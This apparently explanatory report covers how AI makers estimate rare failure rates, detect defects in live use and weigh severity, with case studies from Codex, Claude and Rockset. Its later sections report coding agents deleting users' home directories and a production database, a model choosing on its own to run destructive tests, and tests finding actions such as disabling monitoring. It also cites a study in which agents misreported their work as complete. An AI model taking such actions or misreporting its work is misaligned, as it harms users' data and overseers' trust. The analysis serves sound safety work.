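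The summary also reports that the method's error for misaligned actions was 0.05 on the probability scale, against 0.12 for the simpler fit. The advantage was smaller where a forecast matters most, when the behaviour has not yet appeared in the test. In cases where no test query had reached a 50% chance of the misaligned answer, the error was 0.14 for the method and 0.18 for the simpler fit.

The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate may lead a maker to release a tool it would otherwise have held back. The line underestimated the worst-query risk for misuse in 34% of forecasts, and the log-normal fit underestimated it in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it about half the time.

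Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across only up to three orders of magnitude, since checking a forecast for a billion queries would mean running a billion queries. They argue that extrapolating further should work, but they have not shown it. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This assumption can fail because people trying to misuse a model change their queries when the old ones fail, and ordinary users give a tool harder work as it improves.

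The number of samples needed is another limitation for coding agents. For most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues used behaviours whose probability they could compute without sampling. When they estimated probabilities by sampling, they needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total. An agent's failure may depend on hundreds of requests and on what the tools return, so the maker would have to run each task repeatedly from the beginning. If it could run a million sessions, it could simply count failures and, if there were none, rule out rates above three in a million for those tasks.

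### When a forecast comes out too low

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the errors in these forecasts come from. Some of the error depends on which queries are in the test set, and on average this makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that about one query in 1,000 would exceed the highest of 1,000 scores. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the true rate is closer to one in 1,800, while the rate for the tenth highest score is close to the assumed one in 100. Scores therefore appear to rise faster with rarity than they do.

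The forecast will also be wrong if the tail isn't straight. The line will overestimate scores if they level off among the rarest queries and underestimate them if they climb faster there.

The largest underestimates occur when the test set lacks a kind of query that deployment contains. The line then describes only the common kinds of query, while a rare kind produces the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum gave an example of a model that had to keep a password secret, where 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. About 87% of random test sets of 44 prompts would contain none, but a deployment set of 891 prompts would usually contain at least one.

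The Claude Code fault that began after an idle hour is the same kind of problem. In a test set of uninterrupted sessions, every task would have received its normal score, and the line would have forecast failures only for users who never leave a session idle for an hour.

An earlier version of the paper, *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, says that forecasts are typically too high, and that this is the safer way to be wrong. The later version adds contrary evidence. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This is one behaviour on one dataset, but it is enough that a maker should not count on forecasts being too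 high rather than too low.

A larger test set helps because it is more likely to contain the rare kind of query. If a situation makes up a share s of traffic, a random test set needs about 3/s queries for a 95% chance of including it at least once. For example, 0.05% of ChatGPT messages indicate suicidal thinking or intent, so a test set would need about 6,000 random messages for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. It would need about 31,000 for the same chance of including at least ten, and some of those could be easy to answer well.

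When the maker already knows about a situation, testing it separately takes far less work. The maker can run a thousand sessions in that situation and a thousand in ordinary conditions, then weight the two failure rates by each condition's share of traffic. This does not help with a situation that nobody has thought to include, which only live traffic is likely to reveal.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast one from the other, and use the forecast's error as a training signal. In the password game, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, and so the typical error by a factor of nearly eight. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it cut the squared error by a factor of 14.

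This kind of training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become more predictable by getting worse. In one run without the safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The researchers' main method prevents this by using only the parts of the training signal that would lower a query's risk. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on artificial tasks. The method also can't prepare a model for kinds of queries missing from the training data.

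### Making the failure common and correcting for it

Researchers have also found ways to measure a rare failure with fewer samples. They alter the model so that it fails often, measure the failures there, and work back to the original model. The oldest technique of this kind is **importance sampling**. It weights each failure by how much less likely the original model was to produce the same text:

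estimated rate = (1/k) × the sum, over all failures, of p(x)/q(x)

Here k is the number of samples, p(x) is the probability that the original model produces the text x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 samples from the altered model are failures, and the original model was 10,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each failure then counts as 0.0001. The sum is 0.01, and dividing it by 1,000 gives a rate of one in 100,000.

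ARC, an alignment research organisation, tested importance sampling on very small language models by altering the inputs rather than the model. It tried to estimate how often a random input would make a model choose a particular next token, with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling beat methods that fitted a curve to the model's internal activity. ARC still sees a use for curve fitting when nobody can find an input that causes the failure, because importance sampling then has nothing to weight.

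Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They made a model less safe by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, then searched for the settings that gave the most stable estimates. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they report that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The researchers acknowledge that the comparisons with direct sampling are less reliable for the rarest failures. The direct estimates used 10,000 samples per request, which would contain one failure on average at a rate of one in 10,000.

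In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri blend the next-token scores of Qwen 3 4B and a copy of it with the ability to refuse largely removed. They measure how often each of a series of blends complies with a harmful request, starting with blends that comply often and moving towards the original model. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line, which they extend to the original model to estimate its rate.

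The "30×" in the title refers to the samples saved in sorting risky prompts from safer ones. The researchers took requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to pick out the ones it would accept at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method did this as well as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer samples, but this does not show that the estimated rates are accurate. They also report that it beat importance sampling, though they sampled straight from the altered copy, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

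Reichherzer and colleagues combine the two ideas in a method called ALE, which needs copies of a model from before and after a round of safety training. The method reverses the training's change and continues past the original model until the failure is common. It then uses a single batch of about 1,000 labelled samples to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls on the way back. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. ALE also needs several thousand unlabelled samples, so it mainly saves grading.

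The accuracy of importance sampling depends on whether the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. On one coding task, Reichherzer and colleagues found that none of the original model's failing programs appeared among the altered model's failures. The importance-sampling estimate was about 75 times too low, while the straight-line estimate from the same samples was 31% too high. On short expressions, where there was essentially one way to fail, importance sampling was slightly more accurate than the straight-line estimate.

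Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain why this problem is hard to notice. If the altered model rarely produces one form of the failure, most batches won't contain it, so the estimate is too low even though the samples look consistent with one another. Occasionally the missing form turns up with an enormous weight, and the estimate jumps far too high. Their method retrains the altered model in small steps, with a penalty that discourages it from concentrating on a few easy ways to fail.

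For events rarer than one in 10 million, Yang and colleagues report an average gain of over 800 times compared with direct sampling, even after accounting for the retraining. These results come mainly from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and from artificial events such as the appearance of particular tokens, chosen because their true probability can be calculated independently. The estimates were still off by a factor of up to about 16 in the range that covered 95% of repeated runs.

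*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a different method, multilevel splitting, which breaks the rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, if each of six steps has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance. The method needs a score that shows how close an output has come to failing. An agent's session may offer no such score, since it can look normal until the agent deletes the wrong folder.

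None of these methods makes up for a poor grader. Importance sampling estimates how often the grader would flag the original model's answers, including the false alarms. If the true rate is 0.01% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, even a perfect importance-sampling estimate would be 0.11%. The experiments also used single prompts and fairly short outputs, so the efficiency gains may not carry over to an agent session with hundreds of requests.

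### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on the rate the maker expects, the number of sessions it can run, and whether it has access to the model's weights or token probabilities. A company that builds a coding agent on someone else's model usually can't alter the model, so it has to count failures directly. The model's developer has more options, but for most failures with rates above 0.01%, counting is still the simplest method and requires the fewest assumptions.

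| Expected rate or question | Sampling budget | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | About 10,000 sessions at 1% to estimate the rate to within a fifth; 28,000 per version to tell 1.00% from 1.25% | Count failures and give an exact binomial interval | Too few different tasks |
| 0.01% to 1% | 300 to 30,000 clean sessions to rule the rate out; 10,000 to a million to estimate it | Count failures, use the rule of three if there are none, and read the flagged sessions | False alarms outnumber real failures |
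| About 0.001% to 0.01% on a given prompt, with access to the model | 500 to 1,000 graded samples, plus several thousand ungraded ones for ALE | Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) or ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | The altered model fails in different ways |
| Which prompts are riskiest, with access to a less safe version of the model | As little as a thirtieth of direct sampling | Blending two models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Good sorting but inaccurate rates |
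| Below 0.001%, for an event that a program can check exactly | A retraining run, then about a hundred samples per estimate | Iterative Unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Untested on large models and agents |
| The worst query among up to 1,000 times as many as in the test | 100 to 1,000 queries, each with an elicitation probability | Line through the highest scores (Jones and colleagues) | The test lacks a failure mode that live traffic contains |
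| Below 0.001%, without access to the model | At least 300,000 clean sessions to rule the rate out | Direct counting if affordable, otherwise monitoring in live use | Users meet the failure first |

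## Telling a defect from ordinary variation in live use

After an AI tool is released, its maker learns of many failures one at a time, from users who can't see the servers or anyone else's sessions. Engineers can rarely tell from one bad answer whether a fault or chance produced it, so they look for signs that the failure has a cause they could remove.

### Signs of a removable cause

A failure that begins on a particular date suggests that something changed around then, since ordinary variation has no start date. But a company that ships, say, ten changes a week will have made one within a day or so of almost any date, so the timing may be a coincidence. Complaints can also give the wrong start date, because they may begin well after the fault does, even after it has been corrected. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 in November 2026, it undercounted most subscribers' use of their Codex quota.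 Clubic's *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2* describes the complaints that followed the correction, which made subscribers run out of quota up to 40% faster.

Another sign of a defect is that the failure occurs mostly on one machine type, in one version or under one setting. Suppose engineers have eight reports, and five come from a machine type that handles 10% of traffic. If the machine type made no difference, the chance of five or more would be about one in 2,300. But engineers who check 200 unrelated groups of that size have about an 8% chance of finding at least one such cluster by luck. Failures can also cluster under a harmless setting if the people who prefer it, such as developers with very large codebases, have more failures anyway.

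A distinctive symptom is one that hardly ever appears in a working system. A few Thai words in an English answer are suspicious, whereas a wrong guess about an ambiguous request is weak evidence of a defect because models make such guesses every day. A distinctive symptom does not identify the cause, however. Codex and Claude both produced stray foreign text in 2025, and their developers traced it to different bugs.

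Engineers can also try to reproduce the failure by rerunning the session with the same prompt, model version, hardware and any other conditions they can control. For a rare failure, they need many runs with the suspected cause and many without it. If the failure doesn't appear, they may have run too few sessions or held the wrong conditions constant. If it does seem to appear, it may be a different failure with the same symptom.

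Many investigations never find a cause. OpenAI uses Codex agents to investigate slowdowns in ChatGPT. The agents work out when a slowdown began, which requests it affected and whether a deployment or a settings change could explain it. In just over three months they ran more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in over 600. Some of the others may have been false alarms. Speed is also easier to investigate than quality, because a server can measure how long every response takes but not how good it is.

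### One apparent bug that was two

*Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes in Rockset, a database that ChatGPT uses to search documents and past conversations. Rockset's engineers made a mistake that anyone investigating an AI tool could also make, although Rockset is not a language model and a crash is easier to recognise than a bad answer.

The program was crashing when a function finished and the processor jumped to an address that held no code. In some crashes the return address was empty, and in others the stack pointer, which tracks the program's place in its working memory, was off by eight bytes. The engineers studied a few crashes closely and looked for one explanation that fitted them all. They ruled out faulty hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine, and they ruled out the code that handles exceptions (errors that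 interrupt a program's normal flow) because some crashes occurred where the program used no exceptions.

When they ran out of explanations, they had ChatGPT write a script to sort every crash file from the previous year by type. The crashes fell into two groups.

| | Stack pointer off by eight bytes | Empty return address |
|---|---|---|
| Where | One region | Many clusters and regions |
| When | Clear start date | More often recently, but no clear start |
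| Cause | One physical machine that miscalculated | A timing bug in GNU libunwind, a widely used software library |
| Could engineers reproduce it? | No, despite several weeks of stress tests | Yes |

The engineers had ruled out two explanations, and each was correct for one group of crashes. They had rejected a hardware fault because of the empty-address crashes, and exceptions because of the faulty machine's crashes. Their mistake was treating all the crashes as one problem, and studying a single crash more closely could not have corrected it. Collecting cases had not been enough either, because their log searches missed some crashes and included unrelated ones.

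Both groups also contained many crashes in the same function, which had made a single cause look more likely. The faulty machine spent most of its time running that function, and the program threw the exceptions that triggered the libunwind bug only while inside it.

The libunwind bug was more than 18 years old. While the library handled an exception, an interruption could overwrite the address the program needed next, but only during a gap of one instruction, about a ten-billionth of a second. Rockset interrupted itself about every hundredth of a second, so each exception had about a one in 100 million chance of hitting the gap. But an overloaded machine could throw 10,000 exceptions a second, enough to cause a crash about every three hours.

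Rockset's engineers had seen no such crashes until they made a change earlier in the year that caused each interruption to use more memory. Even then, the crashes stayed rare until the load increased. Anyone looking for a change at the time the crashes became common would have found the higher load but missed the earlier change.

Taking the faulty machine out of service ended the other group of crashes. This is good evidence that the machine caused them, even though nobody could make it fail on demand.

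### The Codex investigation

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. According to Tibo, neither OpenAI's own use of the tool nor its top-line product metrics showed a problem. OpenAI assigned some of its best engineers to investigate anyway, because the team did not understand what users were reporting.

A top-line metric can easily barely change during a rare failure. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of users return each week and a bad session lowers a user's chance of returning by 20 percentage points. If 0.25% of users have a bad session, the share who return falls from 80% to 79.95%, which nobody would notice among the usual weekly changes.

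Automatic measures of quality can fail too. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, fell as its conversations grew longer. A measure of its consistency rose between turns 6 and 15, while accuracy was falling. The measure declined only long after most of the accuracy had been lost. None of the detectors the researchers tried passed their early-warning tests.

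OpenAI needed better reports, so it changed the feedback command in Codex to let engineers trace a problem conversation to the hardware that ran the model. It also moved all its employees to the setup that customers used, so that staff could encounter the same faults. To narrow the possible causes, engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. They were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. A separate group spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one by one.

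To look for patterns across all users, OpenAI trained models to predict hourly user retention from features of the requests, such as the Codex version, operating system, time of day, hardware and subscription type. Retention is a rough measure of quality, because people also stop working when they have finished. Users on different hardware may also differ in other ways. But OpenAI also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and found slight performance problems on some older machines. The retention models gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines.

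Many users complained about compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. In evaluations, performance did fall with each compaction in a session. A growing share of sessions used compaction, so average quality could fall without any new bug. OpenAI changed the code to avoid summarizing summaries and added a warning to keep conversations short.

Users also said that tasks were taking much longer, although OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. The measurements and the complaints could both be right, because a session with fast responses can still take a long time if the model keeps waiting for a command to finish.

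The language switching in under 0.25% of sessions came from a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that its output fits a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model was trained on, and the model sometimes continued them in another language. Engineers found the bug before confirming that it could explain the reports.

The team checked several other explanations and found no significant regression.

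| Possible cause | What the team found |
|---|---|
| A new version of Codex | Equal performance on a number of evaluations of versions from 0.40 onwards, with about 10% fewer tokens after an improvement in 0.45 |
| Changes to the software that passes requests to the model | Two extra newline characters, with no effect on performance, after a review of more than 100 code changes |
| Web search | No contribution to a regression |
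| Two months of changes to the prompt | No contribution to a regression |
| Errors in setting the working directory | No change in how common they were |
| Delays that affected some users more than others | Up to about 50 extra milliseconds per request from authentication |

Tibo concluded that no single large problem explained a consistent decline. The team instead blamed a combination of smaller problems and changes in behaviour over time. But a search like this can only rule out causes where engineers look, and the team missed at least one serious fault.

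In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, Codex user johnzfitch traces that fault to a version released on 1 October 2025. Before running a developer's tools, Codex removed some environment variables, which are settings that programs use to find the software libraries they need. On certain setups, the tools then switched to slower libraries without an error message. In the user's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71, about 11 times as long. The user reported this on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. OpenAI acknowledged in its release notes that the fault had caused slowdowns of more than ten times. According to the note accompanying the fix, developers had made Codex remove the variables as a general security precaution.

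OpenAI's October evaluations had covered the faulty version. They probably missed the problem because it depended on how users had installed libraries on their own machines. The fault may account for some of the reports that Codex was slow, but it does not refute Tibo's conclusion, because the complaints began two weeks before the faulty version was released and the fault affected only some users.

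### Anthropic's token-selection bugs

While Anthropic's misrouting bug was active in August 2025, two other bugs affected how Claude chose its next token. One came from a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. From 25 August, an optimisation on these servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely, so Claude sometimes put a Thai or Chinese word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in code. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process, though this test will not catch a wrong English word.

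The bug in top-k, the step that finds the most probable tokens, could remove the most likely one from consideration. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so this step has to compare probabilities held on many chips. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate search that should have made mistakes only among the least likely tokens.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. Different parts of the program used different levels of numerical precision, so they could rank different tokens as most likely. The engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, since they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Once it was removed, the approximate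 search sometimes returned completely wrong results.

The search failed only for certain model configurations and batch sizes. The batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, changes with traffic, so the same prompt could work in one batch and fail in the next. Whether the search failed also depended on the operations that ran before and after it, and the code gave correct results on ordinary processors. An engineer who reran a user's prompt on another machine therefore did not recreate the conditions that caused the failure.

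Anthropic runs benchmarks before a release and then tries changes on a small group, but these checks missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault affects 2% of the tasks in a benchmark and Claude recovers in three cases out of four. The score then falls by at most half a percentage point. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, identical runs of a coding benchmark differed by much more than that, so a single run would not reveal the fault. Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and developed new ones that better distinguish working systems from broken ones.

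Anthropic's privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the failures, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The reports they had were confusing because three bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the load balancing change that worsened the misrouting, but the engineers did not immediately connect the two.

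Anthropic observed the top-k bug in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change for that model on 4 September. It undid the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 despite extensive investigation, but undid the change there too as a precaution.

This was a sensible decision, because failing to reproduce such an erratic bug is weak evidence that it is absent. Suppose the engineers initially thought there was a 50% chance that Sonnet 4 had the bug, and that their tests had a 30% chance of exposing it if so (both figures are invented). After the tests found nothing, the chance that the bug was there would be

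0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%

The tests would have lowered the chance by only nine percentage points. Avoiding the risk also meant losing only a little efficiency. Engineers had found that an exact search was no longer much slower than the approximate one, so Anthropic switched to it.

### The goblin habit

A quirk that seems harmless when engineers first measure it may no longer seem so a few months later. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar, and OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%.

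OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. One goblin metaphor does little harm, and a rare word can become 175% more common and still be rare.

With GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose more sharply, and OpenAI investigated again. This time it found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

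The Nerdy instructions asked for playful language, which could have explained this concentration. To find out whether training had also contributed, engineers looked at the reward signals, which score a model's answers during training so that it learns to produce more like the high-scoring ones. They compared the scores of answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with the words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked, compared with about half if the words had made no difference.

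The reward applied only to Nerdy training, but the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins spread beyond it. Engineers tracked these mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions and found that both rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to later training that reused some of the model's own answers as examples, which strengthened the habit. Many of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

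GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and never offered it with GPT-5.5. An engineer who relied only on the concentration of goblin mentions in that personality might have expected them to disappear when it was retired.

By April, OpenAI knew that mentions of goblins were becoming more frequent from one model to the next and that a specific reward had encouraged them. A single mention was no more harmful than it had been in November, but if the company had left the reward in place, later models might have mentioned goblins too.

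### What user complaints can show

Users can find faults that a maker's own tests miss, as they did with the missing environment variables in Codex. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of the failure rate, because it depends on three things:

complaints = sessions × failure rate × chance that a user reports a failure

In the autumn of 2025, more people were using Codex, they were using it more often, and OpenAI was encouraging them to send feedback, so the number of reports would probably have risen even if the failure rate had stayed the same. Comparing groups of users is more reliable than counting reports. If publicity makes everyone twice as likely to report a failure, the total doubles, but the share of reports from each type of hardware does not change.

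Users often can't tell which part of a service has failed. In the OpenAI forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, people describe freezes, possible outages and poor work as if they were one problem. On 1 December 2026, a fault affected the dashboards that show OpenAI's business customers their usage, but not the models. More than 80% of reports on the outage tracker Downdetector at the time still concerned ChatGPT, according to IBTimes Australia's *Is ChatGPT Down?*.

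Similar complaints may have different causes. ASCII.jp's *ChatGPTの利用枠が“異常な速さ”で減る？* reports that, from late October 2026, users said their Codex quotas were running out abnormally fast, one in 4 minutes and 21 seconds. In June, OpenAI had traced a similar problem to mistaken limits on some accounts. Another fault is therefore plausible, but users also suggested that the tool was repeatedly reading old conversations or data from external tools.

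In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 code repositories and counted a failure only when the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A language model picked out 29,896 possible cases, and a second pass checked each one against quotations from the session.

Only 16,118 cases passed the check, so a maker that relied on the first pass would have counted nearly twice as many failures. In some of the rejected cases the developer had not objected, and in others the agent might have done the missing work outside the log. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining cases and judged 93% of them genuine.

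The most common failure, in 38% of cases, was breaking a rule the developer had stated. In 23%, the agent misreported its own work, for example by calling a feature complete just before the developer hit an error in it.

This method misses failures that developers fix without comment. A developer will probably object when an agent ignores an instruction, but may just fix a small coding mistake, so the counts understate some kinds of failure more than others. The logs also came from people who chose to make them public, and Tang and colleagues warn that these people are likely to be early adopters.

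Differences in failure rates between tools are similarly hard to interpret. There were 0.132 failures per user message in code editors and 0.051 in command-line tools. The command-line agents may have worked better, or people using editors may have watched more closely and objected sooner. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks.

The overall failure rate fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken rules made up a growing share of the failures. That share can grow even if agents break rules less often. For example, if failures fall from 40 to 20 per 1,000 messages and broken rules fall from 10 to 8 (invented figures), the share rises from 25% to 40%.

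Failures also clustered by project. After a session with a failure, the next session in the same repository had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. An unfixed fault could produce this pattern, but so could a difficult project or a developer who objects often.

The logs were least useful for finding causes. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in 27% of cases, including about half of those where the agent wrote faulty code. Their most common label, at 36%, was a failure to follow a clear instruction, which describes what happened but not what an engineer could repair. They suggest recording more information, such as snapshots of the project. This would help engineers reproduce failures, but the maker would have to collect more of its users' code.

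## Where severity moves the line

To compare two kinds of failure, a maker needs to know how much one occurrence costs the person it happens to, as well as how many occurrences to expect:

expected loss = sessions × rate × loss per occurrence

Suppose a coding agent has 10 million sessions a month and two known failures (the figures are invented). One garbles an answer in 0.25% of sessions and wastes a minute of the user's time. That makes 25,000 garbled answers and about 417 lost hours a month. The other deletes a user's files in one session in a million, and the user spends 40 hours rebuilding the work. That makes ten deletions and 400 lost hours a month.

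Few makers would fix the garbled answers first, even though they are slightly worse by this measure. When users reported in July 2026 that Codex had deleted their files, OpenAI investigated what it called "a handful of reports" and published an explanation within a week.

### Why equal totals are not equally urgent

The garbled answers cost 25,000 people a minute each, while the deletions cost ten people a working week each. Most people can absorb a lost minute without noticing. Someone who loses a week may miss a deadline or lose a client, so the fortieth hour usually hurts more than the first. The expected loss ignores this because it counts every hour the same. A maker can correct for it by raising the loss to a power:

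weighted loss = sessions × rate × (loss in minutes)^a

When a is 1, this is the ordinary expected loss. When a is 1.2, the ten deletions weigh about 4.6 times as much as the 25,000 garbled answers, and when a is 1.5, about 47 times as much. At 1.5, the deletions would have to occur in only one in 47 million sessions for the two failures to be equally bad. Nobody can measure the right exponent, because it represents how much worse the maker thinks it is for one person to bear a loss than for many people to share it.

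Before anyone knows who will be unlucky, every user runs the same risk. A developer with 1,000 sessions a year can expect to lose 2.5 minutes to garbled answers and 2.4 minutes to deletions. The developer may still prefer that the maker fix the deletions, because people often pay more than their expected loss to avoid a rare disaster, as they do when they buy house insurance.

Deletions may also be irreversible, and the maker usually can't know which users have another copy. If 80% of the affected users can restore a backup in two hours and the other 20% need 192 hours to rebuild their work, the average is 40 hours, but the users without backups bear 96% of the lost time. Some files, such as family photographs, can't be rebuilt at all.

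Two cases involving Anthropic's Claude show how much the outcome can vary. The developer Sebastien Guillemot asked for a script to safely clean up after his agents. While testing the script, Claude deleted his 700 GB home directory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Guillemot recovered most of the data from version control, session logs and other records. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes and also destroyed the stored history the developer could have used to restore them.

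Users of a chat assistant have also accepted the risk of some poor answers, but not the risk of an agent deleting their data. They can usually read an answer before acting on it. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* points out that an agent with permission to delete files can carry out its mistake without waiting for anyone. If the agent deletes a company's database, customers who never chose to use it also bear the loss.

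Finally, the maker knows much less about the rate of the rarer failure. If a test of 30,000 sessions found no failures, the true rate could still be almost 0.01%. At 0.01%, 10 million sessions would result in 1,000 deletions and 40,000 lost hours, a hundred times the figure in the example.

### The file deletions in Codex

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family of models, the investor Matt Shumer gave Codex a cleanup task on his Mac. He used Sol, the most capable of the three models, in a highly autonomous setting called Ultra mode. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), the main agent started a sub-agent to review the work, and the sub-agent got the value of the `$HOME` variable wrong and ran a command to delete his home directory. Shumer stopped it, but most of his files were already gone.

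Three days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos wrote that Sol had "just deleted my entire production database", the live database that a company's product depends on, as quoted in it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*, Lemos had earlier defended the model to colleagues and blamed Shumer's loss on Shumer's own settings. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, adds that Sol had decided by itself to run "destructive integration tests", and that a third developer, Joey Kudish, reported deleted files.

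Willison (2026) quotes the explanation that Thibault Sottiaux, the head of the Codex team and the "Tibo" of the 2025 investigation, gave by 16 July. The deletions happened most commonly under three conditions:

- The user had turned on full access, which lets the agent run commands anywhere the user could.
- Codex was running without its sandbox, a barrier that limits which files the agent's commands can change.
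- Auto review, which checks risky actions and rejects them, was off.

The model then tried to change `$HOME` to define a temporary directory, and deleted the real home directory by mistake.

`$HOME` is an environment variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, such as `/Users/anna`, where many programs save their settings. An agent can test a program without touching those settings by pointing `$HOME` to an empty scratch folder, running the program, and deleting the scratch folder afterwards. But the new value may apply to only one command. When the agent then runs `rm -rf "$HOME"`, which deletes a folder and all its contents without asking for confirmation, `$HOME` may point to `/Users/anna` again. The mistake can happen this way, though Sottiaux's statement did not include that detail.

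The explanation fits Shumer's case well but Lemos's poorly, because an agent can wipe a database during a test without confusing two folders. Sottiaux's phrase "most commonly" also leaves room for other causes, so fixing how Codex handles `$HOME` would not necessarily have saved Lemos's data. Assuming that both cases have the same cause could mislead investigators, as it did the Rockset engineers, who lost weeks by treating two kinds of crash as one.

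Earlier reports suggest that agents were making similar mistakes before Sol. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Claude's diagnosis of a case in which Claude Code had deleted most of a user's Mac. The command was supposed to remove three project folders but also included `~/`, the user's home directory. In March 2026, a Codex user reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026) that files had disappeared from the desktop and several project folders. Another user in the thread had asked Codex to delete unnecessary project files and reported losing 700 GB from across the drive. Both had used GPT-5.4. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily verify the two Codex reports.

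### What OpenAI knew before release

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on launch day, reports a test of whether a model can finish a task without overwriting the user's own changes and data. Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but the two models scored the same on a combined measure that also required finishing the task. OpenAI had given earlier models extra instructions to be cautious, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them so that the model could be more independent.

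In separate tests on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although the absolute rates remained low. Mediafax reports that Sol also took more actions at "severity level 3" in simulations of real use. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI had also observed that instructions to be especially persistent made the model more likely to take destructive actions instead of asking.

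OpenAI therefore knew about the general tendency before it released the model, though these results don't show that it knew about the confusion over `$HOME`. A test of overwritten edits can miss that confusion, because an agent can avoid overwriting any edits inside a project and still delete the folder that contains it.

The system card also treats a low absolute rate as reassuring for mild failures. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% of responses with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with Sol. OpenAI judged that this still met its safety standard because the rate remained low. That argument is reasonable when each occurrence does little harm, but the acceptable rate for deletions has to be much lower. In the invented example above, a rate of 0.07% would mean 7,000 deletions a month.

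### The repair and the missing rate

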